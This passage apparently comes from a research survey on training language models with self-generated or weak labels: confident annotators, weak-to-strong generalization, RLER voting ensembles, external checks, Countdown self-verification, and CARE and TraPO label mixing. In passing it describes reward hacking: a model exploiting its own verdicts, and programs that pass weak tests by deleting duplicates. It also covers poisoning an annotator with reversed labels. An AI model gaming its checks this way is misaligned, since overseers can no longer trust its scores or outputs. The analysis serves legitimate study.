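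The annotator's labels contradict people's on a third of pairs, yet training on them works better than training on people's own labels, probably because individual human verdicts are noisy and the annotator learns what many of them have in common. Its most confident labels would then be those that many similar verdicts support. In an earlier experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter strong model, training on the most confident 30% of the annotator's labels gave 70.0%, compared with 66.7% for all of them and 65.7% for human labels.

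This averaging removes scattered errors and keeps systematic ones. Afzali and colleagues planted harmful examples with reversed labels in the annotator's training data. As the share of these examples rose from 5% to 20%, the strong model's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1%. The annotator can also be confidently wrong without planted examples. Its weight doesn't necessarily match its accuracy, though Afzali and colleagues call the weight "well-calibrated" because it lies between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a user wants to get away with not paying taxes, and both answers are irrelevant remarks about where to get an unnamed item. The annotator reversed the human verdict on this pair with a weight of 0.9999.

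For repeated self-training, the most serious limit is that the annotator is reliable only on the kind of answers it was trained on. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote new answers throughout training and the annotator judged them, the score on one dataset was 55.1%. With a dedicated reward model of about the same size as the annotator, the score was 85.3%, so the annotator's small size doesn't explain the low result. Afzali and colleagues show that the new answers looked quite different from the stored ones, and suggest the annotator would have to be updated as the model changes.

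### Trusting the student over the teacher

Earlier work had put the confidence on the other side. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A strong student that imitates its teacher too closely also learns the teacher's mistakes. They therefore added a confidence term to the loss:

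loss = (1 − α) × (error against the teacher's label) + α × (error against the student's own top choice)

With a teacher at about GPT-2's level, this method brought GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. In this case, relying on the model's own confidence improved its performance.

The same formula shows when the method would fail. Suppose the student gives the wrong answer W a probability of 60% and the right answer R 40%, and the teacher correctly labels the question R. With α at 0.75, the two terms pull R's probability towards 25%, below its starting point, so the student becomes more certain of W. With α at 0.25, they pull it towards 75%. If the teacher is wrong and the student prefers R, a high α protects the right answer. The method helps when the student is right in most of their disagreements, as is likely when the student is GPT-4 and the teacher is GPT-2. The teacher's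 labels bring in outside information only if some of the correct ones can still override the student's preference.

Later work applied weak supervision to preferences. Afzali and colleagues built on a 2025 method by Tao and Li, which uses a small teacher model's likelihoods to label preference pairs for a larger student model. Their own method uses the teacher's confidence, not the student's, to decide which labels matter.

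### Several models voting together

A second model adds information where its mistakes differ from the first model's. Tan and colleagues, whose three measures of reward bias appeared earlier, use this in a method called RLER. By default it trains two copies of a model, each updating on its own half of the questions. Both copies write eight responses to every question, and the program combines them in three steps:

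1. **Shared vote.** It averages the two copies' answer shares and declares the answer with the highest average the winner.
2. **Blended reward.** A response earns (1 − α) times its answer's average share, plus α if its answer won. Here α is the pair's confidence in the winner, based on the shares and the token probabilities.
3. **Selection.** It keeps fewer responses with the winning answer when α is low, and keeps most responses with rare answers.

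After training, the program merges the copies' weights into one model.

Suppose one copy gives W five times, R twice and something else once, while the other gives R six times and W twice. R wins the pooled vote by eight to seven, so the second copy corrects the first. Ignoring the adjustment for token probabilities, α is 0.5, so R gets a reward of 0.75 and W gets 0.22. If the second copy instead gives W five times and R three times, W wins by ten to five and gets 0.86, against 0.12 for R. The selection step then drops half of the W responses and keeps every R response, but the reward still favours W.

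Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.5% on six mathematics tests when trained with RLER, compared with 33.0% when trained with an ordinary majority vote and 38.9% with an answer key. Co-rewarding, the best other method that didn't use true labels, reached 35.3%. RLER therefore scored 2.2 points higher than Co-rewarding and 1.4 points lower than training with the answer key, which Tan and colleagues report as relative differences of 6.2% and 3.6%.

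The gap was far larger on the generated arithmetic problems, where a four-copy version of RLER reached 71.5% and training with an answer key reached 93.2%. RLER also reduced the share of the problems that the small model got right at least once in 16 attempts, from 89.2% before training to 75.8% afterwards.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from having more than one model. On the six mathematics tests, a single model with the blended reward reached 36.0%, achieving two thirds of RLER's gain over the majority vote. But on arithmetic, the shared vote alone raised accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 5.8 points from blending the reward in a single model.

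All the copies start from the same model, so they begin with the same misconceptions. In the main experiment, voting started only 0.5 points more accurate than the pair's average member. This advantage rose to 4.9 points during training and ended at 2.1. Using eight copies instead of two, with the same total number of responses, made almost no difference to accuracy (37.2%).

Shared errors limit the accuracy of a majority vote, however many models take part. Suppose three models are each right on 70% of questions. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right on 78%. If they all make the same mistake on one fifth of the questions and only their other errors are independent, the vote is right on 77%, and adding more models of the same kind can't raise that above 80%. The models also agree on that fifth of the questions, so the wrong label looks safe by every measure of disagreement.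 Models from different developers may share fewer mistakes, but Tan and colleagues didn't mix model families within an ensemble.

### Checks outside the model

A reward based on the result of running a program doesn't depend on any model's judgment, and He and colleagues call rewards of this kind external. They describe several systems that use them. LADDER trains a model to find integrals, which are hard to derive, but it can test the answers by computing numerical values at sampled points. Absolute Zero creates programming tasks and executes code to get the correct results. AlphaProof trained on millions of mathematics problems translated into a formal language, in which a proof checker accepts or rejects each step.

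He and colleagues point out that a compiler doesn't become a weaker check as the model improves, but a fixed set of tests can. If the tests for a sorting program never include repeated numbers, a program that deletes duplicates will pass, and a model trained on those tests for long enough may start producing such programs. Similarly, a proof checker can't detect mistakes in how someone translated the original problem into formal language.

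Existing text is another outside source. In one method that He and colleagues describe, a model reasons before predicting the next piece of a document and is rewarded for how much the reasoning improved the prediction. The model can't alter the document to suit its beliefs. But the reward measures agreement with what someone wrote, so the model is rewarded as much for predicting a common misconception in the text as for predicting a fact.

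### Who supplied the reward in the Countdown experiment?

He and colleagues tested their claim about external rewards on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 20 from 4, 7 and 8, the player has to search for an expression such as 7 × 4 − 8, but checking it takes two small calculations.

They trained base versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles. The model wrote an expression and was then prompted to check that the expression used each number exactly once and equalled the target, and to answer "True" or "False". That verdict appears to have been the training reward. One sentence in the paper says that a correct scoring program computed the rewards, but the paper also calls the model's verdict the "proxy reward used during training" and tracks how often it was right, which would make no sense if the program had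 supplied the reward. The program's scores were most likely used for tracking and for a comparison run with true rewards.

The model judged its own answers, and the reward included no outside check. By the birthday test, the method brings in no new facts. The researchers did supply the rules of the puzzle and a list of steps for checking them, and the model had to do a calculation it hadn't done when writing the answer. But calling this "external" obscures the difference between a program that computes 7 × 4 and a model that predicts the result.

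It still worked better than rewarding high average log-probability, for both models. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own judging, but then recovered. He and colleagues report that their accuracy settled above 50%. This is weak evidence, because a judge that always answers "True" is right as often as the solutions are. The better evidence is that the true score kept rising throughout.

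The result also depended on the model and the prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of two checking prompts, but a version already tuned to follow instructions improved with both, with accuracy rising from above 60% to above 80%.

Self-checking should therefore help when a model fails to find a good answer but could identify one. It can't catch an error that affects both generating and checking. If a model calculates 7 × 4 as 27, it will accept 7 × 4 − 8 as a way to make 19. A birthday can't be checked with an easier calculation, so a model that has learned the wrong date will probably approve it.

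### Mixing in true labels

If outside labels are the remedy, a developer needs to know how many are enough. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 base models on the DAPO mathematics problems with a majority-vote reward and replaced some of the votes with correct answers. These are average accuracies on six tests:

| Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
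| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True labels where they change training most (20%), votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE: 20% true labels, some votes, the rest dropped | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True labels only, for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Adding true labels for a random 20% of problems barely helped, and most of these runs still collapsed. Training on that 20% alone worked better than combining it with votes on the other problems. So the true labels were useful, but the wrong votes cancelled their effect.

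This differs from the image experiments, where guaranteeing 16 true labels in each batch of 100 helped a great deal. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *TraPO* that the labels helped there because photographs share a small set of classes, so a correctly labelled dog helps with other dogs. Each mathematics problem has its own answer, so knowing one doesn't reveal the next.

Wang and colleagues measure what a true label would change by comparing the scores that GRPO gives the responses under the true label and under the vote:

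gap = √( Σ (score under the true label − score under the vote)² )

In the earlier example with five Ws, two Rs and one other answer, the vote scores W at +0.77 and R at −1.29, while the true label scores W at −0.58 and R at +1.73. The gap between the two sets of scores is 5.3, out of a maximum of 5.7. In the simplest version of their theory, the two updates point in largely opposite directions.

Nobody can compute this gap before buying the label, so their method, CARE, predicts it. One small classifier estimates whether the vote is right, using the model's internal vectors, the lengths of the responses and the spread of answers. CARE keeps the votes that look most reliable. For the other problems, a second classifier estimates how many of the outvoted responses are correct. CARE buys labels where the expected gap is largest and drops the remaining problems. Both classifiers learn from the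 labels bought so far. CARE did better than using the actual gap to choose which labels to buy, presumably because that comparison method kept the votes on all the unlabeled problems, including the wrong ones.

CARE can still miss a confident mistake. If its classifier accepts a wrong vote, the program keeps that vote and never requests the true answer. If all eight responses give W, the gap is zero, which is correct because the true label would give every response a reward of zero and GRPO would learn nothing from it. An answer key can reward R only if the model sometimes writes R. To teach an answer that the model never gives, someone has to write it for the model to imitate or to train on as the chosen answer in a preference pair.

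Yang and colleagues also found that simply mixing labelled and unlabelled problems helps little. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems and an entropy reward to training on 1,000 labelled problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by only 0.6 points. Their method, TraPO, tracks how the share of correct responses to each labelled problem changes during training. For each unlabelled problem, it tracks the share of responses that agree with the majority answer, and it trains on the unlabelled problems whose curves resemble the labelled average. This raised accuracy to 42.6%, 3.2 points above training on the labelled problems alone. The best method without labels reached 38.3% with 45,000 problems.

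Resemblance to the labelled average is a weak test of any single problem. Suppose that average rises from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.6. A problem on which the model is becoming surer of a wrong answer, with agreement of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, has a similarity of 0.999. It therefore ranks above a problem that the model gets right 90% of the time throughout, which has a similarity of 0.987. *GeoMin* (2026) makes the related criticism that the rule leaves out valuable problems. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) instead uses a small labelled set to find thresholds for which problems to label and which to filter out.

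All of these labels are answers to mathematics problems. The evidence on repeated rounds of preference tuning is thinner. In the DICE experiments, mixing in original preference data added almost nothing once a length penalty had removed the main bias. Afzali and colleagues' annotator learned from tens of thousands of human labels and was still inaccurate on new answers the model wrote. This suggests that the age of the labels may matter as much as their number. A few hundred new labels on the model's current answers could help more than a large set collected before training, though these experiments didn't compare the two.

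### Preferences that nothing can verify

No program can decide whether a reply is too blunt, and He and colleagues acknowledge that many general tasks also lack a rule for counting votes. Tan and colleagues extended RLER beyond mathematics to questions on subjects such as business and biology. But those questions had reference answers, and RLER beat the best competing method by only 0.3 points.

For tone, the outside information has to come from people, and what the model learns depends on who is asked and what they are asked. Afzali and colleagues trained annotators on different mixtures of labels about harmlessness and helpfulness. Compared with an even split, a mixture with 80% helpfulness labels raised the strong model's helpfulness score by 3.5 points and lowered its harmlessness score by 4.4. Someone has to decide how much each quality should count, because neither change is an error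 that better labelling would remove.

People may also disagree about value judgements. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, DPO on their labels gives the model only a mild preference for A, while self-labelling in favour of A pushes it towards certainty. The model's confidence would then overstate how much people agree, even though it picked the more popular answer.

Honesty is partly checkable. A search can show that a date is false, but a model that sincerely repeats a date it learned wrongly is mistaken, not dishonest. Judging honesty requires comparing what the model states with what its own evidence supports. The model's confidence is relevant to that comparison, but rewarding confidence would encourage the model to sound sure without grounds.

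It is also hard to know whether a safeguard has worked on such questions. Afzali and colleagues treat human labels as correct when they test the annotator, then rely on a reward model to conclude that the annotator's labels are better for training. Either the human labels were noisy or the reward model favors the same kinds of responses as the annotator. Asking several more people to judge the pairs on which the annotator and the original labels disagree would help show which explanation is right.
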